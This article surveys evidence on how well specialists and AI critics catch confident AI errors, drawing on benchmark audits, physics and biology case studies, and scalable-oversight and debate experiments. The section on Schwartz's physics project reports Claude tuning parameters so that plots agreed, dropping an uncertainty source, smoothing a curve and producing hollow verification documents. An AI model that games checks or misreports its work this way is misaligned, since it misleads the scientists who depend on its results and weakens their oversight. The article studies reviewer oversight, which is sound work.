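Other mistakes required some work. In a geometry question, the key gave a formula for the dimension of a space that depends on a number n. The formula looked reasonable, but trying small values of n showed that it was wrong, and the correct formula is n(n + 1)/2. A question about excitons (bound pairs of an electron and a hole in a semiconductor) confused three different energies and arrived at a negative value for one that must be positive. The corrected binding energies are 2 eV for the lowest state and 0.08 eV for the third.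 They fit the standard formula for an exciton confined to two dimensions:

E(n) = R / (n − ½)²

With R = 0.5 eV, the formula gives 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 eV for n = 1 and 0.5 / 6.25 = 0.08 eV for n = 3. Someone who knows the formula can do this check in under a minute, but a reviewer who only reads the rationale might not think to do it.

At least one of the corrections is debatable. In speculative decoding, a fast model proposes the next words and a slower one accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the slower model accepts when both models are the same. The original answer was slightly less than always, because graphics processors round numbers differently in the two steps. The auditors changed this to always, which is correct for the algorithm on paper, but an engineer who ran the test might well see the original result. The reviewers who approved the original answer may therefore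 not have missed an error.

The models' accuracy on the revised questions rose from 8–20% to 43–52%, which suggests that they had often given the right answer and been marked wrong. But the audit may have inflated the rise, because the auditors used model answers to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Zhai and colleagues say that experts made the final decisions, but if those experts favoured answers on which models agreed, scores would have risen even where the models were wrong.

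### How testing on models concentrates errors

Much of the 18% or 29% error rate could come from the rule that a question is accepted only if the models get it wrong, rather than from experts often writing wrong answers and reviewers seldom noticing. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly will nearly always be marked wrong, so questions with wrong keys easily meet this rule.

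Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. The organisers discard every question the models solve, which removes 85% of the 950 with correct keys. About 143 of those remain, along with all 50 with wrong keys, so the error rate rises from 5% to 26% (50 of 193) before reviewers read any questions.

In general, if w is the share of submissions with a wrong key and s is the share of sound questions that the models solve, the error rate among the questions kept is:

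w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s))

The problem gets worse as models improve. With the same 5% of wrong keys, the error rate among the remaining questions is 10% if models solve half of the sound questions and 51% if they solve 95% of them. The formula assumes that models never give the same wrong answer as the key. If they matched a fifth of the wrong keys, the rate in the earlier example would be 22% instead of 26%.

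The example keeps 19% of submissions, about the same share as Humanity's Last Exam, where 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions. At that rate, 18% of the kept questions could have wrong answer keys even if only about 3% of submissions did. The comparison is rough, because authors may have submitted several versions of the same question, and the later review may have removed more faulty questions than sound ones. Still, it shows that careful authors could produce a benchmark with many errors. The reviewers would then have faced a much higher proportion of wrong answers than they had reason to expect.

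*From Small to Large* (2026) describes what seems to be a real case, in medicine. Twelve models answered a large set of exam questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 then audited the answer keys for 612 of the questions without seeing the models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined each question that Claude had flagged. At least eight models gave the same answer on 94 of the questions that every model had failed according to the published key. The reviewer upheld the flag on 59 of these 94 (63%), and in 45 cases the reviewer's own answer matched the models' answer.

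Flags were much rarer elsewhere, standing for 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed. Of the 125 flags that stood in total, at most six were for the remaining 73 questions, 60 of which every model had answered correctly. The calculation predicts this pattern, but the audit relied on Claude. If Claude has the same misconceptions as the twelve models, it will flag correct answer keys on exactly the questions where the models agree on a wrong answer. Clinicians would have to review the flagged questions to rule this out.

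Benchmark organisers can reduce the problem by rechecking the questions that no model solves. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark whose organisers returned such questions to the people who wrote them. The question writers also had to submit a full solution with each question, and in several cases writing it out revealed a mistake and changed the answer. A specialist who didn't write the question would be a stronger check, however, because a writer who misunderstands the mathematics might repeat the mistake.

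*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports that most of the apparent model errors were due to faults in the benchmark, which may be another example of this effect. As models improve, a larger share of their disagreements with approved answers is due to reviewers' errors.

### The narrow range of one chemist's expertise

Benchmark organisers usually match reviewers to questions by broad subject, such as chemistry, but *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this is too coarse. Each question shows a molecule or reaction, describes an effect reported in a published paper, and offers four explanations. All four refer to real features of the structure, but only one is the main cause given in that paper. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions and options, with instructions to make the options equally confident and avoid hedging. The wrong options therefore resemble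 confident AI errors more closely than the mistakes in GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam do, although the chemists knew that exactly one option was correct.

Eight chemists, five of them faculty members and the others doctoral or postdoctoral researchers, answered 600 questions without seeing the source papers. They averaged 73%, with individual scores from 68% to 80%. GPT-5.4 scored 77% on the same questions.

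One of the eight, a faculty member with more than 15 years' experience in organic and medicinal chemistry, also marked which questions fell outside his field. He scored 94% on questions within his field and 42% on the rest. The counts in the table are derived from Chen and colleagues' figures on how his mistakes overlapped with the model's.

| | Within his field (340 questions) | Outside his field (260 questions) |
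| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemist right | 320 (94%) | 110 (42%) |
| GPT-5.4 right | 240 (71%) | 220 (85%) |
| Chemist right when GPT-5.4 was wrong | 90 of 100 | 10 of 40 |
| Chemist wrong when GPT-5.4 was right | 10 of 240 | 120 of 220 |

If he had reviewed the model's answers and rejected every one that differed from his own, he would have rejected at least 90% of the wrong answers and 4% of the correct ones within his field. Outside it, he might have rejected as few as 25% of the wrong answers, along with 55% of the correct ones. The figures for wrong answers are minimums because he would also have rejected a wrong answer if he had chosen a different wrong one himself.

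Outside his field, he would have done better to accept everything the model said, which would have left an error rate of 15%. Accepting everything is sensible for a reader who wants the best available answer, but a reviewer who does so won't catch any errors.

The chemist answered without seeing the model's choice or its reasoning, so he might have done worse reviewing its actual answers. The clinicians who read GPT-4's arguments before answering accepted about half of its wrong answers. He also decided which questions were outside his field, and he may have put some there because he found them hard. Those questions weren't harder for GPT-5.4, which did better on them than on the ones within his field. But he is only one chemist, and the paper gives no such breakdown for the other seven.

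Together, the eight chemists were much more reliable than any one of them. At least five chose the paper's explanation on 94% of the questions, and it received the most votes on 99.7%. Two or three of the eight were wrong on 414 questions, and on 78% of these they chose different wrong answers. A panel like this would catch many errors that a single chemist would approve, as long as its members have different specialities and answer before they talk to each other.

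## Cases from research where a specialist caught or missed an error

Experiments and audits count the errors reviewers catch but rarely record how reviewers noticed them. Working scientists sometimes describe this in detail. The main accounts come from quantum theory, particle physics and microbiology. In each, at least one specialist missed a serious error before someone found it.

### An idea from GPT-5 in a physics journal

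In ordinary quantum mechanics, the Hamiltonian, which determines how a system changes over time, does not depend on the system's state. In nonlinear versions of the theory it does, and physicists have long found these versions hard to reconcile with relativity. Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University co-wrote a 2014 paper on this problem, and in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* he recounts testing several language models on the paper. GPT-5 summarised it well, then proposed a new line of research and produced the core equations of an article that Hsu published in Physics Letters B in 2025.

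The idea starts from the fact that relativity allows many ways of slicing spacetime into successive moments. A theory's predictions should not depend on the choice. Suppose a physicist pushes a slice slightly forward in time at a point x, then at a distant point y. Pushing at y first and x second has to give the same state. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, derives a condition equivalent to this one:

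[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_y N(x) − δ_x N(y)) = 0

H is the ordinary Hamiltonian at each point, and N is the added nonlinear term. The square brackets stand for the difference between applying two operators in one order and in the reverse order. The term δ_y N(x) is the change in N at x from pushing the slice at y.

Hsu had some models generate steps and others check them, and he wrote in the paper that he had checked everything himself. The journal's referees then accepted the paper. At least one referee seems to have engaged with the details, because one of the paper's test cases is called "referee-driven" in the notes to *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of Hsu's podcast, Manifold.

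In his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, at first accepted the mathematics and objected only that Nicolas Gisin and Joe Polchinski had answered the question 35 years earlier. Two days later he added the main fault, which is that the condition does not test for nonlinearity. *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) demonstrates this by comparing three linear Hamiltonians with their nonlinear counterparts.

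| Kind of Hamiltonian | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local (the term at each point involves only that point) | Passes | Passes |
| Nonlocal (it also involves distant points at the same moment) | Fails | Fails |
| Nonlocal with a delay (it involves other points in the past, within reach of light) | Fails | Fails |

A test for nonlinearity would give different results in the two columns. These are identical, so the condition detects nonlocality instead.

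It overlooks entanglement, which is central to Gisin and Polchinski's argument. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two entangled particles with opposite spins, and Bob's Hamiltonian includes the nonlinear term λ⟨Z⟩Z. Z is the spin along one axis, and ⟨Z⟩ is its average value, which is +1 for up and −1 for down. Before anyone measures, ⟨Z⟩ is 0, so the term is zero. If Alice measures her particle and finds it up, Bob's is down, so ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1 and the term immediately becomes nonzero, however far away Bob is. But Alice's measurement operator commutes with Z (their order makes no difference), so a test that checks only whether such operators commute does not detect this effect.

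Hsu acknowledges that the local nonlinear theory meets the condition if operators at distant points commute, but argues that nonlinear evolution destroys this property and the theory therefore fails. Oppenheim called this step unwarranted. Two months later, Lajos Diósi of the Wigner Research Center for Physics in Budapest published a disproof, *Comment on “Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics”* (2026). He redid the calculation in the standard form used in field theory, in which the nonlinear term acts on the state but not on the field operators. The operators therefore still commute, and the condition holds.

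Diósi also argues that Hsu misapplied his own earlier work, in which the nonlinear term was nonlocal, to a local theory. If so, Hsu's familiarity with the subject may have made the faulty step look more convincing to him.

Both critics would call the paper's argument wrong, but they would judge its conclusion differently. Oppenheim holds that local nonlinear theories violate relativity, for the reason Gisin and Polchinski gave. Diósi holds that the equation remains consistent with the freedom relativity gives to choose how to slice spacetime, even though measurements on entangled particles would allow signals faster than light. They may differ partly over whether a test of consistency should include measurements.

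Hsu replied in the comments under Oppenheim's post. He pointed out that a model David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran designed to avoid Gisin and Polchinski's problem fails the new condition, so the condition might be "more powerful than you think". He added that physicists still propose nonlinear theories, so the question deserves another look. His reply doesn't address the local case, where Oppenheim's objection is strongest.

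The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri takes a more favourable view in *AI's First Physics Paper*. He agrees that the condition detects nonlocality, but considers it useful for exposing nonlocality that is hard to see, as in Kaplan and Rajendran's model. He also raises a problem that Oppenheim did not. Long before Hsu's paper, Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan had shown that evolving even the simplest quantum field between arbitrary slices generally fails in more than two dimensions. Hsu answered that their result concerns slices far apart, while his condition concerns small pushes. Whether this distinction saves the approach is still in dispute.

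By November 2026, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) had called the claim that nonlinear theories typically fail the condition "rebutted". This verdict is not neutral, because the paper proposes its own theory, which has to satisfy the condition.

It is unclear how much of the mistake came from GPT-5. The model proposed the condition, which is a correct requirement but tests for something else. Nobody has said whether a model or Hsu came up with the faulty argument about commuting operators. Oppenheim reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the flaw when he asked them to review the paper, but these models are a year old. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, Hsu had warned that even experts can miss such models' mistakes.

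### A calculation with a known method

In *Vibe physics*, an account on Anthropic's website, Harvard particle theorist Matthew Schwartz describes how he guided the company's Claude Opus 4.5 through a physics problem using only written instructions. He deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself.

The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. At C = 3/4 its distribution has a kink, the Sudakov shoulder, where the usual approximation breaks down. The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), removes a false spike there by summing the most important terms from every order of the approximation.

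Within three days, Claude completed 65 of the project's 102 planned tasks and wrote a 20-page draft. The equations seemed right and the plots matched expectations. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he questioned a term containing ln 3, and Claude replied that it had been "masking the problem". It had adjusted parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors.

After a few more days of corrections, Claude could find no more mistakes and produced a plot with a convincing uncertainty band. Schwartz then discovered that Claude had dropped one of the three standard sources of uncertainty because the effect looked too large, and had altered the curve to make it smoother. The correct plot in the finished paper looks similar, so even an expert could not have told from the plot's appearance that it was wrong.

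The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Every later result depended on this formula. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. He corrected Claude in two sentences, saying that one part was wrong and that it had to derive a new function from first principles.

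Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard checks to run, although Claude needed only about five minutes for each. One was renormalization group invariance. Each part of the formula depends on an energy scale that the physicist chooses, and this dependence has to cancel in the complete prediction. Another was the fixed-order limit. When a physicist expands the full formula term by term, the early terms have to match the ordinary calculation. Every check exposed bugs in the equations or the code.

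Some of Claude's apparent checks did not verify anything. Claude wrote documents in which it claimed to verify the expansion, but they contained coefficients that were not in the paper. It also replaced a complicated formula in the code with a simple product of two factors. When one factor equals 1, the product equals the other, so agreement in that limit was not evidence that the formula was right elsewhere.

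Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations. He took agreement among all three as a good sign, but still found several places where they had all missed terms, including a log(4π) left over from a standard procedure for removing infinities.

Getting the results right took about a week of the two-week project. Schwartz estimates that the project would normally have taken a year, so the checking did not cancel out the time saved. But these were favourable conditions for catching errors. He knew the method, expected to check every step, and could ask for more detail whenever he wanted. A journal referee sees only the finished draft, where the fabricated plot would have looked fine. His account also can't include any errors he missed.

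### One gene and 453 predictions

Biologists usually can't calculate what a protein does, so they depend more on experiments and earlier literature. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), a team led from KAIST in South Korea, trained a model on 22 million enzyme sequences to predict the functions of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. They described it in *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*.

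The model takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns an Enzyme Commission number (a four-part code for the reaction an enzyme catalyses) and a score. It is not a chatbot and gives no rationale, so any persuasive writing was in the researchers' own article.

Kim and colleagues applied the model to poorly understood proteins from the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and obtained predictions for 464 of them. They randomly chose three for laboratory tests, and all three catalysed the predicted reactions. The article passed peer review at Nature Communications.

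The model predicted that one of the three, YciO, does the same job as TsaC, an enzyme that helps chemically modify the molecules that cells use to build proteins. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) describes how Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, recognised the mistake when she read the prediction. She had studied the gene more than a decade earlier. *E. coli* cannot survive without TsaC even when researchers make it produce extra YciO, which could take over if it did the same job.

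The laboratory measurement may have been correct. Kim and colleagues measured YciO's activity at roughly 6 to 13 times the published values for a TsaC-type enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (2025), de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues compared YciO with *E. coli*'s own TsaC under similar conditions. YciO produced 0.14 nanomoles per litre per minute, while TsaC produced 2,800 nanomoles, which is 20,000 times as much.

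YciO probably evolved from a copy of TsaC and may have kept a trace of TsaC's activity. A chemist who asked only whether YciO can catalyse the reaction would accept the prediction, but a microbiologist who asked what it does in a living cell would reject it. The model's scores did not indicate a problem with YciO, which scored 0.91, while the other two proteins scored 0.63 and 0.61.

After this discovery, de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues went through 453 of the predictions individually, using databases and published experiments.

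| Verdict | Predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Correct, but already in the main protein database | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than the existing entry | 27 |
| Correct and missing from the database | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by other evidence | 119 |
| Same function wrongly repeated for many proteins | 126 |

They therefore judged 245 predictions (54%) to be wrong and only three to be both correct and missing from the database. They accepted the prediction for one of the two other proteins tested in the laboratory and called the prediction for the second uncertain.

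Most of these errors took less specialised knowledge to catch than the YciO error. The model predicted that one protein makes mycothiol, a compound that *E. coli* does not produce. It labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a family of signalling enzymes, although none resembles that family and experiments had already confirmed a different function for eight. A reviewer could have found the problem by looking up these proteins, but reviewers are unlikely to look up several hundred entries in a supplementary file.

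The peer-reviewed reanalysis appeared in July 2025, 20 months after the original article. Years of laboratory work had taught de Crécy-Lagard enough about one gene to recognise the error as she read. Checking the remaining predictions took one search after another. Chance also helped, because Kim and colleagues had chosen their three test proteins from 179 candidates. If they had picked a different transferase (the class of enzyme to which the model assigned YciO), the prediction about YciO would have been one entry in a long list.

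### What exposed the errors

An author reading about their own paper is in much the same position as de Crécy-Lagard was with YciO, as the NASA scientists showed. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a recent example. In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had published with Kirsten Jack in 2018. Claude wrote that poetry improves memory by 27%. The study had analysed poems about environmental change by members of two community groups and had not measured memory or anything else that could produce such a figure.

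Illingworth says that he caught the error only because the paper was his, and that such an exact number makes a sentence seem checked. Another reader could have caught it by opening the paper, which he estimates takes about two minutes, but someone who didn't know the work would have had less reason to look. He says that current models rarely invent references for him, and that the usual problem now is summaries that overstate their sources. An author would probably find an overstatement harder to notice than an invented experiment.

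In these cases, specialists who had already worked on the same gene or paper caught errors fastest. Illingworth and de Crécy-Lagard didn't need to be suspicious beforehand, because the false claim contradicted something they already knew. But very few people know any one gene or paper this well, and an editor can't easily tell who they are. Prior knowledge can also lead a specialist to the wrong objection. Oppenheim knew the work of Gisin and Polchinski, and he first concluded that Hsu's paper repeated a known result, when it actually used a test that misses the effect they had found.

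Testing a formula on a simple or limiting case requires less specialised knowledge. Many field theorists could have applied Hsu's condition to a linear Hamiltonian in an afternoon and seen that the condition can fail without any nonlinearity. A wrong formula can still pass such a test, as Claude's simplified code did. These tests are most useful when the reviewer picks a case that whoever wrote the formula did not consider.

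An independent calculation is slower, but the reviewer does not need to know the answer beforehand. Diósi found the fault in Hsu's argument by redoing the derivation, and Schwartz replaced the faulty formula by having Claude derive a missing piece from first principles. But the calculation has to be independent in substance. Three models checked the same steps for Schwartz and overlooked the same terms. Biologists cannot settle a question like the role of YciO by calculation. They need an experiment on living cells, which in this case someone had already performed.

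### Why cases cannot give a hit rate

People can only report errors that someone has found. Even when a specialist missed an error, we know about it only because another specialist caught it later. If scientists made 100 confident AI errors public, readers couldn't tell from that number whether the scientists had caught 90% of 111 errors and missed 11, or caught 5% of 2,000 and missed 1,900.

The published cases are also unlikely to be typical of the errors scientists catch. A physicist who corrects a wrong sign in a chatbot's answer has no reason to write about it. Hsu's paper attracted scrutiny because he announced it as possibly the first theoretical physics paper whose main idea came from AI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicised it. An ordinary paper with the same flaw might have drawn no criticism.

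The enzyme analysis gives a proportion because de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues assessed a whole set of predictions. But 54% is the model's error rate on proteins that biologists understand poorly. Calculating the share of errors that the journal's reviewers caught would require knowing which of the 453 predictions they examined, and they may have examined none beyond the three that Kim and colleagues tested.

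## Experiments on helping reviewers find errors

A list of error types helped most of the NASA scientists find invented citations they had missed, and one clinician grew more sceptical of GPT-4 after a warning about its accuracy. Aids like these can help reviewers catch more errors just by making them more suspicious, so it is equally important to check whether reviewers also reject more correct answers.

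The reviewer in the earlier example rejected 12 of 20 wrong answers and 8 of 80 right ones. If a warning led this reviewer to reject 3 more wrong answers and 12 more right ones, the hit rate would rise from 60% to 75%, and the residual error would fall from 10% to about 8%. But the false alarm rate would rise from 10% to 25%, and the AUC would stay at 0.75, so the reviewer would be stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

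### Arguments for both answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), by the team behind *FindTheFlaws*, tested two aids on people who mostly lacked specialist knowledge. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two options. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered unaided, questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. When asked directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Before the conversation, half the participants also read an argument by the model for each option.

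Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always adopting its original answer. Those who read the two arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had originally answered wrong, and 72 of them got it right, a hit rate of 38%. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, or about 100 answers. Together, these rates give an AUC of about 0.60, similar to that of the lay readers who judged answers from explanations alone.

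In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Recchia and colleagues found that reading both arguments seemed to help participants when the model was wrong, with no matching loss when it was right. Wrong answers made up a quarter of the total, so an overall gain of 4 percentage points would mean a gain of about 16 points on wrong answers if nothing changed on the right ones. The hit rate would then be about 45% with the arguments and 30% without.

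The participants' probability estimates are less encouraging. After the conversation, the odds they gave to the model's answer rose on average about fivefold in the group that had not read the arguments and about threefold in the group that had. The researchers found no significant sign that the arguments weakened trust more when the model was wrong. The group that read the arguments also gave less accurate estimates overall. Part of the benefit may therefore come from general suspicion, which can change someone's verdict on a wrong answer they were unsure about while only reducing their confidence in a right one.

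The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer even though the model's earlier answer was wrong. In 20, the model's replies supported the right option this time. In 40, participants found contradictions in the replies, pieced the answer together from what the model wrote, or did both. This kind of questioning therefore exposed about a fifth of the 192 wrong answers. It would work less well on a model that has learned a false claim and repeats it consistently.

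*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which the two sides could answer each other. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Non-experts' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate. In a comparison group, where a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

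The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic, and the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. A debate that only confused them would also have brought them up to about 50%, and with roughly 90 people in the group, 58% is not clearly higher than that. The net gain also combines wrong beliefs people corrected with right ones they abandoned. Participants' confidence provides better evidence. In a pooled sample that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, 61% of all judgments made after the debate were correct, compared with 74% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

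### Twenty minutes of online research

Participants in the first experiment in *Confirmation bias* spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. For the second, the researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK and paid them $17.50 a question to do about 20 minutes of online research on each one. The 48 questions covered the same subjects as in the first experiment. Participants recorded their screens and could not use other AI tools. They estimated the probability of each option before they saw GPT-4's answer, after they read it, and again after their research. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

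Half the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up when checking its answer. For a question about translating a sentence into Lojban, the list sensibly gave top priority to the meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options. The lists did not help. Participants who had them scored 73% and the others 74%, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer.

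The two groups did about equally well when GPT-4 was wrong. When it was right, the group with the lists gained less confidence in GPT-4's answer, so the lists reduced justified trust without helping participants catch more errors. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better lists might have helped more. The disadvantage appeared only among the first 67 participants. The other 39, who worked under revised instructions and earned a bonus for each right answer, did about equally well with and without a list.

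On average, research made participants in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had learned something. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. An explanation with a false conclusion can contain several true statements, and a reader who verifies those may feel they have verified the conclusion too.

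Another possibility is that GPT-4 tended to fail on questions where the easiest sources to find are misleading, so people might have chosen the same wrong option even without seeing its answer. Ten people researched the questions without any AI answer, and they averaged 73%, the same as the group with the lists. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. But ten people are too few to distinguish between the two explanations, and the comparison would have to focus on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

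Professional experience in medicine or law made no detectable difference to the results. Few participants had any, though, and it could have helped only with the questions in their own field.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment gave more hopeful results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studied how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem known as scalable oversight. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant that Anthropic had built. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants didn't have time to read within the five-minute limit.

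| | People alone | Model alone, best method | People with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Story questions | 49% | 67% | 77% |

These figures cover only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task because that person did better alone than the model. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which a scientist with a new research question cannot do.

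People using the model did better than people or the model alone, which suggests that they caught many of its errors, but they may not have done so by questioning it. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam data, they found that participants sent fewer messages on questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on questions they got wrong (5.6). In a repeat experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning the model had exposed its errors, one would expect longer conversations to end in better answers. The researchers suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

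That strategy is enough to produce the observed score. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57% alone:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.57

With the model's help, this person keeps the 43% and copies the model's answers to the other questions. The model was right 57% of the time when the researchers asked it directly. If it did equally well on the questions the person didn't know, the combined score would be about 75%, the same as in the experiment:

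0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

The model would probably do somewhat worse on questions that people find hard. But better prompting raised its overall score to 66%, and participants may have gotten some of that improvement by conversing with it.

In this calculation, nobody evaluates the model's reasoning. The reviewer catches the model's errors on questions they could have answered alone, but no others. If a later model learns everything the reviewer knows, the reviewer will catch no errors, and the two together will score no better than the model alone. The published version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the strategy does not provide meaningful oversight as models improve.

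The reanalysis does not prove that participants worked this way. Hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if people checked the model's claims carefully. On the story questions, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy. Participants could check claims about the stories without knowing the answer, because they could ask for a quotation and search for it in the text.

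### Practice at solving and practice at critiquing

*Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (Borse, Bralin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing students to judge an AI solution: solving a similar problem and practising critique. The comparison can help show whether knowing the subject is enough to catch errors. The participants were 24 groups of three students in an introductory university physics course, mostly future engineers. Each group spent about 30 minutes on a problem about a sphere rolling down a slope. Fifteen groups solved it themselves, while the other nine critiqued a solution by OpenAI's o4-mini, guided by 15 questions about such things as its choice of physics, its mathematics and its logic.

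All the groups then judged o4-mini's solution to a harder problem about a small ball rolling inside a spinning bowl. The solution contained much of the correct analysis but omitted the numerical integration needed to plot the ball's height over time, and gave only a qualitative result.

Many of the groups that had solved the first problem accepted this solution, largely because it looked polished and organised. Several others objected to it because they misunderstood the physics themselves. Several of the groups that had practised critiquing noticed the missing integration or an undefined symbol, as experts had. Borse and colleagues describe these patterns without counting them and call the comparison exploratory. The experts also gave the solution 4 or 5 out of 5 in every category, so high marks were not always a sign of carelessness.

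The critiquing practice probably taught students something, because suspicion alone would not have led them to the same fault the experts found. What they learned may have been quite specific, since some groups had already flagged the qualitative plot in the practice solution as something to verify. It is unknown how the practice affects students' judgment of correct answers, because they had no complete and correct solution to judge. Practice that helps them find a missing integration might also lead them to reject a sound derivation that omits routine steps.

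### AI critics

A reviewer can also ask a second model, or the same one again, to list possible faults in an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write such critiques of summaries. According to *FindTheFlaws*, people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. The critiques helped people find both naturally occurring flaws and flaws planted to mislead readers.

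A 50% increase could mean that the share of errors caught rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The figure also leaves out the effect on correct answers. Critics can invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out, and a reviewer who believes an invented problem will reject a correct answer. A newer result from *ExCritique* (2026), which describes a visual tool for checking AI-generated explanations, also leaves out the effect on correct ones. In a short, timed task, participants found more faulty explanations with this tool than with a simpler one, but that could partly be because they flagged more explanations of every kind.

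Critics must be able to find errors themselves to be of much use. In early 2025, Recchia and colleagues asked five models to judge whether solutions from *FindTheFlaws* were sound and, if not, to locate the error. The solutions included the flawed science explanations that experts had edited to be deceptive. On the science questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o were about equally good at recognising flawed solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini were also strong at identifying the error, but GPT-4o did much worse. GPT-4o's verdicts would have given a reviewer a useful warning, but its explanations could have sent them to the wrong step.

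On the medical questions, most of the models did better than a single clinician, who rejected 44% of flawed answers and 8% of sound ones. All these models are now well out of date. The test also measured only what the models could find alone. A clinician who received their critiques might have ignored good ones or believed bad ones.

Newer models still miss planted errors. *FLAWS* (2025) reports that the best model identified errors inserted into scientific papers only 39% of the time, even with ten guesses per paper. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared two proposals for machine-learning experiments that were identical except for one serious flaw. They overlooked many of the flaws and favoured proposals that were specific and followed conventional practice, even when those features contained the mistake. An AI critic may therefore approve the same kind of well-presented error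 that human reviewers miss.

An AI critic can also damage good answers. *HeurekaBench* (2026) tested critics that gave feedback to an AI agent on its answers to biology questions. With one of two open models, criticism at the end of the analysis improved weak answers but made stronger ones worse. The test included no human reviewer who could have dismissed the bad advice.

### What scientists think of AI criticism

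The best evidence from working scientists concerns criticism of research papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had three AI models review the original manuscripts of 82 papers later published in *Nature* and its sister journals. Then 45 scientists with matching specialities spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the AI reviews and from the journals' own referees. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by sufficient evidence.

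| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Criticisms judged correct, significant and well supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-rated human referee | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human referee | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, while human reviews contained about nine on average. The limit may have raised the models' averages by excluding their weaker points. Even so, roughly one in six of their criticisms was wrong. The models' common failings included lacking knowledge of a subfield's usual methods, losing track of material in long papers, and exaggerating minor problems.

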